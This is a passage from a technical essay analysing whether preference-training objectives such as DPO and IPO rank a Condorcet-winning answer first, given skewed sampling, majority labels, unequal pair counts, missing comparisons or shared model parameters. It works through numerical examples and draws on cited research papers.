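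How troubling this is depends on how narrow the majorities are in practice. If 55 percent had preferred Blue to each rival, Blue would have kept first place under this sampler. The proposition rules out a guarantee that covers every possible group, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur. It also depends on the order of choices, because Chen and colleagues fix μ first and then choose a matrix for which it fails. For any single known matrix with a Condorcet winner, some μ does rank that winner top.

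### How far the winner can fall

In the first part of their Proposition 6, Chen and colleagues give a single preference matrix for which the Condorcet winner can rank anywhere from first to second-to-last, depending only on the sampler.

In their matrix, answer 1 beats every other answer by a small margin ε. Each remaining answer beats every higher-numbered answer almost unanimously, with a share of 1 − ε. Here is the matrix for four answers and ε = 0.05.

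| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer 1** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Answer 2** | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Answer 3** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| **Answer 4** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If the sampler draws almost nothing except answer i + 1, each answer's weighted win rate is close to its win rate against that answer. Answer 1, the Condorcet winner, scores 1/2 + ε. Answers 2 to i score 1 − ε, which is higher as long as ε is below 1/4. Answer i + 1 scores 1/2 against itself, and any answers after it score ε. The Condorcet winner therefore has i − 1 answers above it and ranks i-th. Giving each of the other answers a small enough probability does not change its rank, because no other answer ties with it.

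The next table gives the win rates when the sampler draws one answer 94 percent of the time and each of the other three 2 percent of the time.

| Most sampled answer | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Winner's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 2 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.085 | 0.067 | 1st |
| Answer 3 | 0.549 | 0.931 | 0.499 | 0.067 | 2nd |
| Answer 4 | 0.549 | 0.931 | 0.913 | 0.481 | 3rd |

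The Condorcet winner has the same win rate in every row. It falls in the ranking because the sampler often draws an opponent that its rivals beat by wider margins. The 94 percent is needed only for the first row. Drawing answer 4 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1 is enough to put the Condorcet winner third.

The Condorcet winner can never come last, though. Its win rate exceeds one half by Σ_j μ_j (P_cj − 1/2), where every term with j ≠ c is positive. The average win rate of all the answers, weighted by their sampling probabilities, is Σ_i Σ_j μ_i μ_j P_ij. In this sum, each pair of different answers contributes μ_i μ_j (P_ij + P_ji) = μ_i μ_j, and each answer paired with itself contributes μ_i²/2, so the total is (Σ_i μ_i)²/2 = 1/2. Since the Condorcet winner is above this average, at least one other answer must be below it.

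A Condorcet loser is an answer that a majority ranks below each other answer. By the same argument in reverse, its win rate is below one half, so it cannot rank first under any sampler that gives every answer a positive probability. Simpler voting rules can elect a Condorcet loser, as counting first places did in the 21-voter election from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) restates a well-known theorem that, among rules that award points by ranking position, only Borda never elects a Condorcet loser.

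Under uniform sampling, being the Condorcet winner guarantees only that an answer's win rate is above one half. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) proves that the pairwise preferences can be changed to make any answer with an above-average Borda score the Condorcet winner, without changing any answer's score. For example, the share of the five annotators who prefer Red to Green is 1, Green to Blue 0.4, and Blue to Red 0.6. If we subtract 0.2 from each of these shares and add 0.2 to the reverse comparisons, every answer loses 0.2 against one opponent and gains 0.2 against the other, so the win rates under uniform sampling stay the same. Red now beats Green with 0.8 and Blue with 0.6, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

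Five real rankings fit the new shares. Two are Red > Blue > Green, and the others are Red > Green > Blue, Blue > Red > Green, and Blue > Green > Red. IPO and DPO depend on P only through the weighted win rates, so each trains the same policy for both groups. The majority favours Blue in one group and Red in the other, so under uniform sampling no β could make the policy right for both.

### Where uneven sampling comes from

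Most of the candidates come from language models, whose answers can be very unevenly distributed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and used a language model to label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses and a sculptor in 18.4 percent, followed by a long tail of rarer images. These shares overlap because some responses contained several metaphors. Among the 617 that contained only one, the river's share was 85.1 percent.

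If an engineer drew pairs at random from those 617 responses, about 72 percent (0.851²) would pair one river answer with another. The test would rank the sculptor against the weaver mostly by how each does against the river, and a direct majority between the two would count for little. If the river were the Condorcet winner, however, the skew would help it. Other answers would make up at most 15 percent of the draws, so a majority of about 57.5 percent against each rival would guarantee it first place. Time was one of the least diverse of the 12 topics in the study, so this case is closer to extreme than typical.

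Sampling settings can make the distribution more skewed. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from Mistral, describes an online form of DPO in which the current model generates two candidates at temperature 0.7 and a reward model picks the better one. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Suppose each colour were a single token and the model gave Red 60 percent, Green 30 percent and Blue 10 percent. Sampling at 0.7 would raise each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescale, giving about 69, 26 and 5 percent. Green would still be above the 20 percent threshold, so Red would still rank top.

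*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that this sameness makes it harder to learn what people want, because annotators cannot reveal a preference for a kind of answer they never see. For the Community Alignment dataset, the paper replaces ordinary sampling with a negatively correlated method, in which the candidates for a prompt tend to differ from one another. Sampling this way changes the frequencies too, and it makes the two answers in a pair depend on each other.

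Mixing models is another source of non-uniform samples. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) describes some preference pairs that take the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. For other pairs, a GPT model judges a set of candidates. The first version of these judged pairs did worse than an older dataset, and the team suspected that the candidates were all too good to provide a useful contrast. They then included answers from weaker models in every set and used the worst answer as the rejected one, which improved the trained model.

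Deliberately adding weak answers is like raising Green's share. Whether this harms a Condorcet winner depends on how people see those answers. If everyone rejects the small model's output, it behaves like Beige and cannot change which good answer comes first. A weak answer can do harm when, as with Green, some people prefer it to the majority's favourite but nobody prefers it to the rival.

Filtering sampled answers changes how often they appear in the training data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese project LLM-jp, describes drawing four answers per prompt from the model and having a judge model score them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. For ordinary helpfulness prompts, the team kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 out of 10 and the gap was at least 2. Middle-scoring answers rarely reach the training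 data. Suppose the four draws include all three colours and the judge's scores follow the five annotators' Borda totals of 7 for Red, 6 for Blue and 2 for Green. The pipeline would record Red as better than Green, and Blue, the Condorcet winner, would appear in no pair.

Both teams also filtered by length. LLM-jp dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, and the Olmo team limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat and multi-turn data. They reasonably wanted to stop models from learning that longer answers are better. But because a length filter removes pairs rather than single answers, a long answer and a short one may each appear often but never be paired. In that case, no single μ describes the data and the test above no longer applies.

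## For which preferences and labels is the Condorcet winner ranked top whatever the sampling?

No sampling distribution ranks the Condorcet winner first for every group of people, but some groups have preferences for which it ranks first under every sampling distribution. As before, the sampler draws both answers in a pair independently from μ, and every answer has a positive probability.

### The exact condition

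Let c be the Condorcet winner. IPO and DPO rank it top for every μ exactly when

P_ck ≥ P_jk for every other answer j and every answer k.

In words, no other answer does better than the winner against any third answer. In the preference matrix, each entry in the winner's row is at least as large as every other entry in its column.

To see that the condition is enough, recall the difference between two weighted win rates:

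(Pμ)_c − (Pμ)_j = Σ_k μ_k (P_ck − P_jk).

Under the condition, no term is negative. The terms for k = c and k = j are positive, because c beats j by majority and μ gives both answers a positive probability. So c has a strictly higher win rate than any rival.

Now suppose the condition fails, so that some j does better than c against some k, by an amount d = P_jk − P_ck. This k must be a third answer, since c always does better than j in columns c and j. Let the sampler draw k with probability 1 − ε and split the remaining ε among the other answers. Column k then adds (1 − ε)d to j's lead, and the other columns reduce that lead by at most ε, because two entries of P differ by at most 1. So j ranks above c whenever ε < d/(1 + d). A single entry where j does better than c is therefore enough for the Condorcet winner to lose the top rank under some sampler.

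For the five annotators, the unfavourable entry is Red's unanimous win over Green. Blue beats Green with 60 percent, so d is 0.4, and the argument guarantees that Red overtakes Blue once Green makes up more than 71 percent of the draws. The true threshold is 20 percent. The guaranteed one is higher because it is based on the worst case for every other column.

With K answers there are (K − 1)(K − 2) inequalities to check, two for three answers and 72 for ten. A simpler test, sufficient but not necessary, is whether the winner's narrowest majority is at least as large as any majority among the other answers. If it is, the winner ranks first however the other answers compare with one another. For example, if c beats each of three rivals with a 70 percent majority, and the rivals beat one another in a cycle with 60 percent majorities, c ranks first under every μ, although the order of the rivals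 depends on μ.

The four-answer example from Liu and colleagues narrowly misses the condition, and only in one comparison. The third answer beats the first with 54 percent, while the Condorcet winner beats the first with 53 percent. With one more percentage point against the first answer, the winner would be ranked top under every sampler. Even a winner that beats every other answer with 90 percent is not guaranteed the top rank if some rival beats another answer unanimously.

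### Strongly transitive preferences

Suppose two of the three annotators who put Blue first had ranked Green above Red. Two people now rank Red, Green, Blue; two rank Blue, Green, Red; and one ranks Blue, Red, Green. Blue still beats both rivals by three votes to two, but Red now beats Green by only three votes to two.

| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Red** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
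| **Green** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

No entry is larger than the one above it, so Blue ranks first under every μ, Red second and Green third. Chen and colleagues call a matrix like this strongly transitive. The answers have an order in which each one beats or ties with those below it. Also, whenever i comes above j and j above k,

P_ik ≥ max(P_ij, P_jk).

So the preference between two answers is at least as strong as the preference between either of them and an answer ranked between them. By their Theorem 8, IPO preserves the whole order of a strongly transitive matrix under any μ. The proof compares the rows of an answer i and a lower-ranked answer j column by column. If k ranks below both, the definition gives P_ik ≥ P_jk. If k ranks above both, it gives P_kj ≥ P_ki, and subtracting both sides from 1 gives P_ik ≥ P_jk. If k lies between them or is one of them, P_ik is at least 1/2 and P_jk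 is at most 1/2. So i's win rate is at least as high as j's whatever the weights. The two can tie, but not if i beats j by a strict majority. DPO gives the same order.

The converse also holds. If ranking by win rate gives the same order for every μ, then putting nearly all the weight on one answer, as before, shows that a higher row must be at least as large as a lower one in every column. For i above j above k, comparing rows i and j gives P_ik ≥ P_jk in column k and P_ij ≥ P_jj = 1/2 in column j. Comparing rows j and k in column i gives P_ji ≥ P_ki, which is the same as P_ik ≥ P_ij. Strong transitivity is therefore necessary and sufficient for the whole order to be the same for every μ. Keeping the Condorcet winner on top requires less, as the example of a winner above a cycle shows.

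Bradley–Terry preferences are strongly transitive. If P_ij = σ(r_i − r_j) and r_i ≥ r_j, then σ(r_i − r_k) ≥ σ(r_j − r_k) for every k, because σ is increasing. The same argument works for any other increasing function, such as the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the usual form of Thurstone's model. In that older model, each answer has a true quality that people perceive with random error.

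This holds only if every answer has the same amount of random error. Suppose people disagree widely about c, whose perceived quality has mean 1 and standard deviation 3. A blander answer j has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3, and a weak answer k has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. Then c is the Condorcet winner, beating j in 53 percent of comparisons and k in 63 percent. But j beats k in 95 percent, so j overtakes c once k makes up about 8 percent of the draws. Divisive favourites are the Condorcet winners most sensitive to sampling, and Blue in the original example is one, with three first places and two last places.

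### What the sampler still changes

Under strong transitivity, sampling can change the answers' probabilities but not their order. According to Proposition 28 of Chen and colleagues, DPO's whole solution is independent of μ if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

Both directions follow from DPO's optimality condition, Σ_j μ_j σ(θ_k − θ_j) = (Pμ)_k. If P_ij = σ(r_i − r_j), then θ = r makes the two sides equal term by term for any weights μ, and this solution is unique up to a constant. Conversely, suppose one set of scores solves the condition for every μ. As μ approaches a half-and-half split between two answers i and j, the condition for i becomes σ(θ_i − θ_j) = P_ij in the limit. This holds for every pair with the same scores, so P is a Bradley–Terry matrix.

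The altered colour example is strongly transitive but doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, odds of 3 to 2 for Blue over Red and for Red over Green would imply that 69 percent prefer Blue to Green, but only 60 percent do. The DPO score gap between Blue and Red is 0.27 under uniform sampling and shrinks to 0.08 if Green makes up 80 percent of the draws and the other two 10 percent each. Blue still has the higher score, but if the reference policy favours Red, a β small enough to rank Blue first under uniform sampling may no longer be small enough.

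IPO's gaps generally depend on μ even under Bradley–Terry, because each gap is β times the μ-weighted average of the differences between two rows of P.

The next table gives these gaps for the altered example under uniform sampling and under a sampler that favours the better answers, drawing Blue 50 percent of the time, Red 30 percent and Green 20 percent.

| Gap, as a multiple of β | Uniform | 50/30/20 |
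|---|---|---|
| Blue over Red | 0.067 | 0.080 |
| Red over Green | 0.067 | 0.050 |
| Blue over Green | 0.133 | 0.130 |

Sampling good answers more often widened one gap and narrowed the other two. Theorem 10 in Chen and colleagues gives a condition under which the gap between answers i and j widens. It assumes that the matrix is strongly transitive and that the change in sampling favours the top, meaning that the change in an answer's sampling probability never increases as we go down the order. The gap then widens if, with k running down the same order, the average of the first m row differences P_ik − P_jk is at least the average of all of them, for every m.

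It works because any such change in sampling is a sum of simple moves, each taking probability evenly from all the answers below position m and giving it evenly to the first m. Each move changes the gap in proportion to the average difference over the first m answers minus the average over the rest, and the condition makes this nonnegative. The differences for Blue against Red (0.1, 0.1, 0) satisfy the condition, but those for Red against Green (0, 0.1, 0.1) do not.

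The gap can stay the same, although the theorem states that it strictly increases. If 70 percent preferred Blue to Green and the other shares were unchanged, Blue's row would exceed Red's by 0.1 in every column, and their gap would be 0.1β for any sampler.

Under Bradley–Terry, the condition always holds for the winner and the runner-up. Their row difference against a lower answer shrinks as that answer gets worse, because almost everyone prefers either of them to a very bad answer. Comparisons with bad answers therefore give little information about which good answer is better. Chen and colleagues extend the result to every pair within a small group of good answers well above a long tail of bad ones, but the extension is too broad as stated. If the best answer has a score of 20 and the next two have 1 and 0, almost everyone prefers the best to either of the others, so sampling it more often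 brings those two closer together.

The sampler also affects how fast training gets to the optimum. Chen and colleagues mention work by Shi, Zhou and Du on samplers that speed up convergence. The derivative of either loss with respect to answer k's log-gain carries a factor of μ_k, so the same error produces a weaker correction for a rarely sampled answer. From the reference policy, the first step of gradient descent on the log-gains moves answer k in proportion to

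μ_k [(Pμ)_k − 1/2].

In the altered example, suppose the sampler draws Blue 5 percent of the time, Red 65 percent and Green 30 percent. Blue's win rate is 0.595 and Red's is 0.525, so Blue ranks top at the optimum. But after one training step Red has gained about 3.4 times as much as Blue, because their gains are proportional to 0.65 × 0.025 and 0.05 × 0.095, and Red would rank top if training stopped there. A real network shares parameters between answers and won't follow this path exactly, but the guarantee for "every μ" covers only the optimum.

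### Majority labels

Engineers can choose how to record people's preferences. They can record only which answer the majority preferred, replacing each share above 1/2 with 1 and each share below 1/2 with 0. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this on purpose, treating the size of the majority as noise.

With majority labels, the Condorcet winner c scores 1 against every other answer and 1/2 against itself, so its weighted win rate is 1 − μ_c/2. Any other answer j scores 0 against c, 1/2 against itself and at most 1 against the rest, so its weighted win rate is at most 1 − μ_c − μ_j/2. The Condorcet winner therefore leads by at least (μ_c + μ_j)/2, which is positive for every μ, so it always ranks top. The result also follows from the exact condition, because no share can exceed 1.

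The next table shows IPO's policy for the original five annotators at β = 3 with a uniform reference. Red and Blue share the remaining draws equally.

| Green's share of draws | Labels | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Vote shares | 46% | 17% | 37% |
| 33% | Majority | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| 60% | Vote shares | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| 60% | Majority | 32% | 10% | 58% |

Under uniform sampling, ranking by majority labels is the Copeland rule, which orders answers by how many pairwise majority contests they win. Blue wins two, Red one and Green none. Under non-uniform sampling, each win is weighted by the beaten answer's sampling probability. The Condorcet winner still ranks top because it beats every other answer.

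With majority labels, every member of the Smith set likewise ranks above every answer outside it for any μ. Let N be the combined probability of the answers outside the set. A member i beats all of those answers, so its win rate is at least N + μ_i/2. An answer j outside the set loses to every member, so its win rate is at most N − μ_j/2. The order within the set can still depend on the sampler. If the majority preferences form a complete order without ties, the matrix of zeros and ones is strongly transitive, and the ranking matches that order for any μ.

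Majority labels treat a 51 percent majority the same as a unanimous one, which leaves DPO without a finite optimum. The Condorcet winner is still ranked top in the limit, because the loss approaches its lowest possible value only if every term involving the winner vanishes, and that requires the winner's lead over each other answer to grow without bound. Whatever the value of β, the policy approaches one that gives only the Condorcet winner. In the colour example, the two annotators who rank Blue last would have no influence on the final policy.

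In practice, engineers would stop early or add a penalty on large scores, and either can undo the guarantee when μ is skewed. With a strong penalty (λ/2) Σ_k θ_k², the scores are close to μ_k [(Pμ)_k − 1/2]/λ, the same pattern as after the first step of training. When the sampler draws Blue 5 percent of the time and Red 65 percent, majority labels for the original annotators give Blue a score of about 0.024/λ and Red about 0.081/λ, so Red ranks first. With a weak enough penalty, Blue ranks first again. IPO has a finite optimum, so it needs no such penalty, but its ranking is just as vulnerable to early stopping.

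### One annotator for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that preference training works well in practice, despite voting theorists' criticisms, because reward modelling satisfies Condorcet consistency under the conditions in which companies collect labels. Their Assumption 3.1 is that, for any two distinct answers to a prompt, exactly one annotator supplies a comparison. The recorded share of annotators preferring either answer is therefore 0 or 1, as with majority labels. Different pairs can go to different annotators, and a single annotator's choices may form a cycle.

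The proof starts from the same optimality condition as the win-rate ranking. With one label per pair, one answer scores higher than another exactly when it has won more comparisons. Among n answers, a Condorcet winner has n − 1 wins and every other answer has at most n − 2, so the Condorcet winner ranks first.

This proof has a gap because the loss has no finite minimum when such data has a Condorcet winner. The limit argument for DPO with majority labels fills this gap, since reward modelling uses the same loss.

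Their proof also assumes that every pair has the same number of comparisons, so it does not cover skewed sampling. The calculation with majority labels extends the conclusion to independent sampling from any μ, provided each pair still has a single verdict. It does not cover pair weights that independent sampling could not produce, and under IPO such weights can rank another answer first. The single-verdict assumption is also less plausible with a skewed sampler, which draws common pairs repeatedly. If a new annotator judges each draw, those pairs collect several votes that may disagree.

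The argument for the assumption is based on labelling practice. Xiao and colleagues point out that a second annotator would double the cost, and they cite OpenAI's account of its early instruction-following models, in which each labeller ranked between four and nine answers. That gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, enough for cycles to be possible in principle. MultiPref does not fit the assumption, since it has four annotators for each pair. Xiao and colleagues describe the consistency as largely incidental, because it results from tight budgets and would disappear if developers paid for more labels. In that case they recommend using majority labels, a method they call Copeland RLHF.

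A more serious limitation is that their Condorcet winner is the answer that won every recorded comparison, which need not be the answer that most people prefer. Suppose the five original annotators stand for a large population and a randomly chosen person labels each pair. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Red always beats Green and beats Blue with probability 0.4, so Red wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4. The labels form a cycle with the remaining probability of 0.24. Reward modelling always ranks the recorded winner first, but that winner is more likely to be Red than Blue.

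Having one person label all three pairs would help a little, because the recorded winner would be that person's favourite, which is Blue 60 percent of the time. Adding annotators also helps, raising the chance that Blue wins both of its majority votes to 42 percent with three independent annotators per pair and to 72 percent with 25. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more labellers.

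A network may not preserve the all-or-nothing values of single labels, because many of the thousands of prompts it trains on pose nearly the same choice. If 60 percent of the labels on such prompts favour one kind of answer and 40 percent another, a network that treats the prompts alike fits the average. That average is again the population's preference share, so the result is again the weighted Borda ranking, which put Red first.

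## What if some pairs are compared far more often than others, or never?

The guarantees so far assume independent sampling, which even a length filter breaks. To cover such cases, let the pair weight w_ij be the number of comparisons between answers i and j, in either order, and let each pair have any weight, including zero.

### Each answer has its own opponents

Replace μ_i μ_j with w_ij in the two losses and differentiate as before. DPO's optimality condition becomes

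Σ_j w_kj σ(θ_k − θ_j) = Σ_j w_kj P_kj for every answer k.

IPO's condition becomes

g_k = Σ_j (w_kj / W_k) [g_j + β(P_kj − 1/2)],

where W_k = Σ_j w_kj is the number of comparisons that involve k.

DPO still reproduces each answer's win rate, but only against the opponents that answer was compared with. In the earlier proof, dividing by μ_k left the same increasing function for every answer. Now each answer has its own function, so a higher win rate no longer guarantees a higher score. Under IPO's condition, an answer's gain is the average gain of its opponents plus β times the amount by which its win rate against them exceeds one half. The same win rate therefore gives an answer a higher gain when its opponents have higher gains.

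With three answers, uneven comparison rates cause no new failures, provided that every pair appears. New failures require at least four answers. Any three positive weights match some independent sampler, with μ_1 proportional to √(w_12 w_13 / w_23) and the other two following the same pattern. For the five annotators, Blue therefore still ranks first exactly when Green's share in that matching sampler is below 20 percent. If Red–Green and Blue–Green comparisons are equally common, Blue ranks first exactly when more than half of all comparisons are between Red and Blue.

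### Four answers and an uneven schedule

Suppose there are four answers, c, a, b and z, listed from most to least preferred, and 90 percent of people prefer the earlier answer in each pair. These preferences are strongly transitive, so c ranks first under every independent sampler.

Suppose almost all comparisons are c–z, a–b and b–z. Because c's only opponent is z, DPO's condition for c reduces to σ(θ_c − θ_z) = 0.9, which puts c above z by ln 9, or about 2.2. Likewise, a is 2.2 above b. The a–b terms cancel in the condition for b, which leaves b 2.2 above z. So a is 4.4 above z and scores higher than c, the Condorcet winner, which is only 2.2 above z. Under IPO, the gaps add up in the same way, but each is 0.4β.

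| Score above z | c | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, three pairs only | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| DPO, all pairs equal | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| IPO, three pairs only (multiple of β) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| IPO, all pairs equal (multiple of β) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The DPO scores for the three pairs imply that 10 percent of people prefer c to a, when 90 percent do.

A few comparisons on the other pairs do not fix this. If the three common pairs have equal weight and each of the other three has r times that weight, IPO's conditions give c and a equal gains when r² + 4r = 1, so r is about 0.24. Under IPO, a stays ahead until the three rare pairs make up 19 percent of all comparisons. Solving DPO's conditions numerically gives a threshold of 12 percent.

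Majority labels protected the Condorcet winner under independent sampling but do not do so here. They raise every IPO target from 0.4β to 0.5β, so a gains 1.0β and c gains 0.5β, and the threshold stays at 19 percent. A group in which everybody ranks the answers c, a, b, z has this same matrix of zeros and ones, so IPO can rank a above c even when nobody prefers a to c.

If every pair has at least some comparisons, DPO with majority labels still ranks c first in the limit, by the same argument as before. But suppose only the three common pairs appear, in equal numbers, and engineers add a penalty on large scores. Then a ranks above c, however weak the penalty is, because b scores above z. If c scored at least as high as a, its lead over z would be larger than a's lead over b. The labels would then push c up less than a, and c would end up with the lower score, which contradicts the assumption.

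DPO still has one safe case, when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons connect all the answers. It then recovers the true scores whatever the pair weights. IPO can rank answers wrongly even then. For example, if c, a, b and z have Bradley–Terry scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, then 99.3 percent prefer c to z, while 88.1 percent prefer a to b and the same share prefer b to z. If only those three pairs are compared, c gains 0.49β over z and a gains 0.76β, although 73 percent prefer c to a. A single comparison can contribute at most β/2, so the two moderate preferences linking a to z add up to more than the near-unanimous preference for c over z.

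### What was known about unequal counts

Most later work on this question builds on Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia's *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020). They studied models, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's, fitted to pooled data in which each pair can be compared any number of times. A system that ranked kidney patients this way was part of their motivation.

Their counterexample has three answers. Answer a beats b by 3 comparisons to 2 and c by 3 to 2, while b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority order is a, b, c, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives b a score of 0.32, a 0 and c −1.26, so the Condorcet winner, a, comes second. If a and b had equal scores, a's condition above would require each to beat c with probability 0.7. With one loss to c, b would then meet its own condition only if it beat c exactly 4 times, and any more wins put b first. They prove that a similar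 example exists for every model whose probability curve is smooth, strictly increasing and strictly log-concave, which includes both models.

At the turning point, each pair has five comparisons, so the failure does not depend on unequal counts. Noothigattu and colleagues also drew the three majority shares at random between 50 and 100 percent and found that the Bradley–Terry fit broke the majority order in 16.6 percent of cases. With equal counts, the fit ranks by total share, and the exact figure is one in six. If the shares for a over b, a over c and b over c are 1/2 + x/2, 1/2 + y/2 and 1/2 + t/2, then b ranks above a when t > 2x + y, which has probability 1/12. The fit puts c above b equally often, but the Condorcet winner, a, still ranks first in those cases.

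They also proved two results for arbitrary counts. Adding a comparison that a wins against b can never lower a relative to any other answer. Also, a ranks at least as high as b if it beat b more often than it lost to b and has more wins and fewer losses than b against each remaining answer. The second guarantee uses raw counts, not shares of wins, so uneven sampling can make it useless. In the four-answer example, c has almost no recorded wins over b because hardly anyone compared them, so the guarantee does not apply to c and a.

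### Practices that create unequal pairs

Pairing the best of several answers with the worst, as the LLM-jp team does, produces pair weights that no independent sampler could. Suppose a model gives c, a, b and z equal probability, and a judge that ranks them in that order picks the best and worst of four sampled answers. Of the 256 possible sequences of draws, 2⁴ − 2 = 14 pair c with a, and a–b and b–z also come from 14 sequences each. The pairs two places apart, c–b and a–z, each come from 3⁴ − 2 × 2⁴ + 1 = 50 sequences, and c–z comes from 4⁴ − 2 × 3⁴ + 2⁴ = 110. So among the 252 sequences in which the best and worst answers differ, about 44 percent produce c–z and under 6 percent compare c with a, its closest rival. IPO still ranks c first here, but c's lead over a is 0.13β, compared with 0.25β under equal pair weights.

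Adding weak answers to every set and rejecting the worst, as the Olmo team did, moves the data towards a hub pattern, in which good answers are mostly compared with bad ones and seldom with each other. If annotators compared Red and Blue only with Green, IPO would put Red 0.5β above Green and Blue 0.1β above Green, so Red would rank first even though no one had compared it with Blue.

Active selection makes the weights unequal on purpose. Han and colleagues choose the pairs that most reduce the expected error in the trained policy, rather than sampling pairs uniformly or from the reference model. In one test, they generated eight answers for each of 175 prompts and collected one label per prompt. Training on the chosen pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference than training on arbitrary pairs. However, their theory assumes Bradley–Terry labels, and under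 that assumption pair weights affect only how precisely DPO estimates the scores. When preferences do not fit that model, the same choice of pairs can change which answer ranks first. Their experiments measured reward and win rates and did not test for this change.

When engineers pay for only one labelled pair per prompt, every other pair is missing.

### Missing pairs

A missing pair isn't necessarily harmful. If annotators never compare Red with Green, Blue still comes first under both objectives, but Red and Green get the same score even though all five annotators prefer Red. If Blue–Green is missing instead, Blue still comes first under IPO. Blue loses first place only if Red–Blue is the missing pair.

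A more serious problem arises when the comparisons split the answers into separate groups. Noothigattu and colleagues show that the best fit is unique only if a chain of comparisons links every two answers. In the four-answer example, suppose annotators compare only c with a and b with z. The DPO loss fixes the gap within each pair at 2.2 but does not determine the gap between the pairs. Gradient descent on the log-gains would raise c and b and lower a and z, each by 1.1. c and b would end up tied, although 90 percent of people prefer c to b.

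A real model fills gaps in the comparisons by generalising. Halpern and colleagues describe reward learning as fitting a parametric function to a sparse sample of comparisons so that it extends to new prompts and answers. Because the answers share the parameters that make this possible, a heavily weighted pair can also change the scores of answers outside that pair.

### When answers share parameters

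*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a minimal example. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO with unrestricted scores would recover the right order for any comparison counts. But the policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering that of the second, the best answer. The starting policy is uniform, with an average reward of 1.

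They then trained on two sets of counts. In the first, the pairs 1–2 and 2–3 had 5 comparisons each and 1–3 had 50. In the second, every pair had 10.

| Method | Policy, counts 5/5/50 | Average reward | Policy, counts 10/10/10 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.03 |
| AuxDPO | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

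With uneven counts, DPO and IPO made the best answer the least likely and left the policy worse than it was before training. This starts at θ = 0, where the derivative of the loss for both objectives has the sign of 0.462 n_12 + 0.381 n_23 − 0.231 n_13, and n_ij is the number of times answers i and j were compared. With 5 comparisons each for 1–2 and 2–3, the order reverses once 1–3 has more than 18. Independent sampling would not have prevented the reversal, because with only three answers, the counts 5/5/50 match a sampler that draws the best answer about 5 percent of the time and each of the others about 48 percent. These preferences are safe under every sampler when each answer's score can vary freely, but not when the answers share a parameter.

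AuxDPO, the method in the last row, adds an adjustable number to each answer's score during training. These numbers account for preferences that the policy cannot express. A penalty keeps them from accounting for preferences that should change the policy, and the final model does not use them. For small changes from the starting policy, reinforcement learning on the true rewards would set θ to −0.5 in this example. AuxDPO reached −0.50 with both sets of counts.

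The gains were large on real models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25 percent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, before training. After training on a public preference dataset, it answered 27 percent correctly with DPO and 39 percent with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when training could change only the last layer or a small adapter, as one would expect if limited flexibility were the cause. These tests did not vary the pair counts, so they do not show how much of the gain came from correcting for uneven counts. AuxDPO also does not address the four-answer example, because it helps the policy follow the scores that DPO would find without shared parameters, and those scores already put a above c.

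Equal counts do not remove the problem either. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, were the first to show this for linear rewards, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features. They say that, by contrast, the result of Noothigattu and colleagues depends strongly on unequal counts. The one-in-six figure shows that that result does not require unequal counts, but linear rewards can also reverse a unanimous preference, which free scores never do when counts are equal.

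Their example has three answers, a, b and c, with a near-copy of each. Most annotators rank a, then b, then c, and the rest rank them the other way round, but everyone prefers c's copy to c. The two are so close together that their comparison hardly affects the loss, so the large disagreements among the other answers determine the feature weights. Those weights happen to put c above its copy. The theorem covers every strictly convex loss that can improve on indifference, which includes DPO's and IPO's. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof and say that it can be corrected.)

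In this example the error is at the bottom of the ranking, and the majority's favourite stays first. Reversing every annotator's ranking and flipping the sign of every feature moves the error to the top. Each term in the loss stays the same, and so do the fitted weights. Most annotators now rank c first, but the fitted ranking puts c's copy first, although everyone prefers c to the copy.

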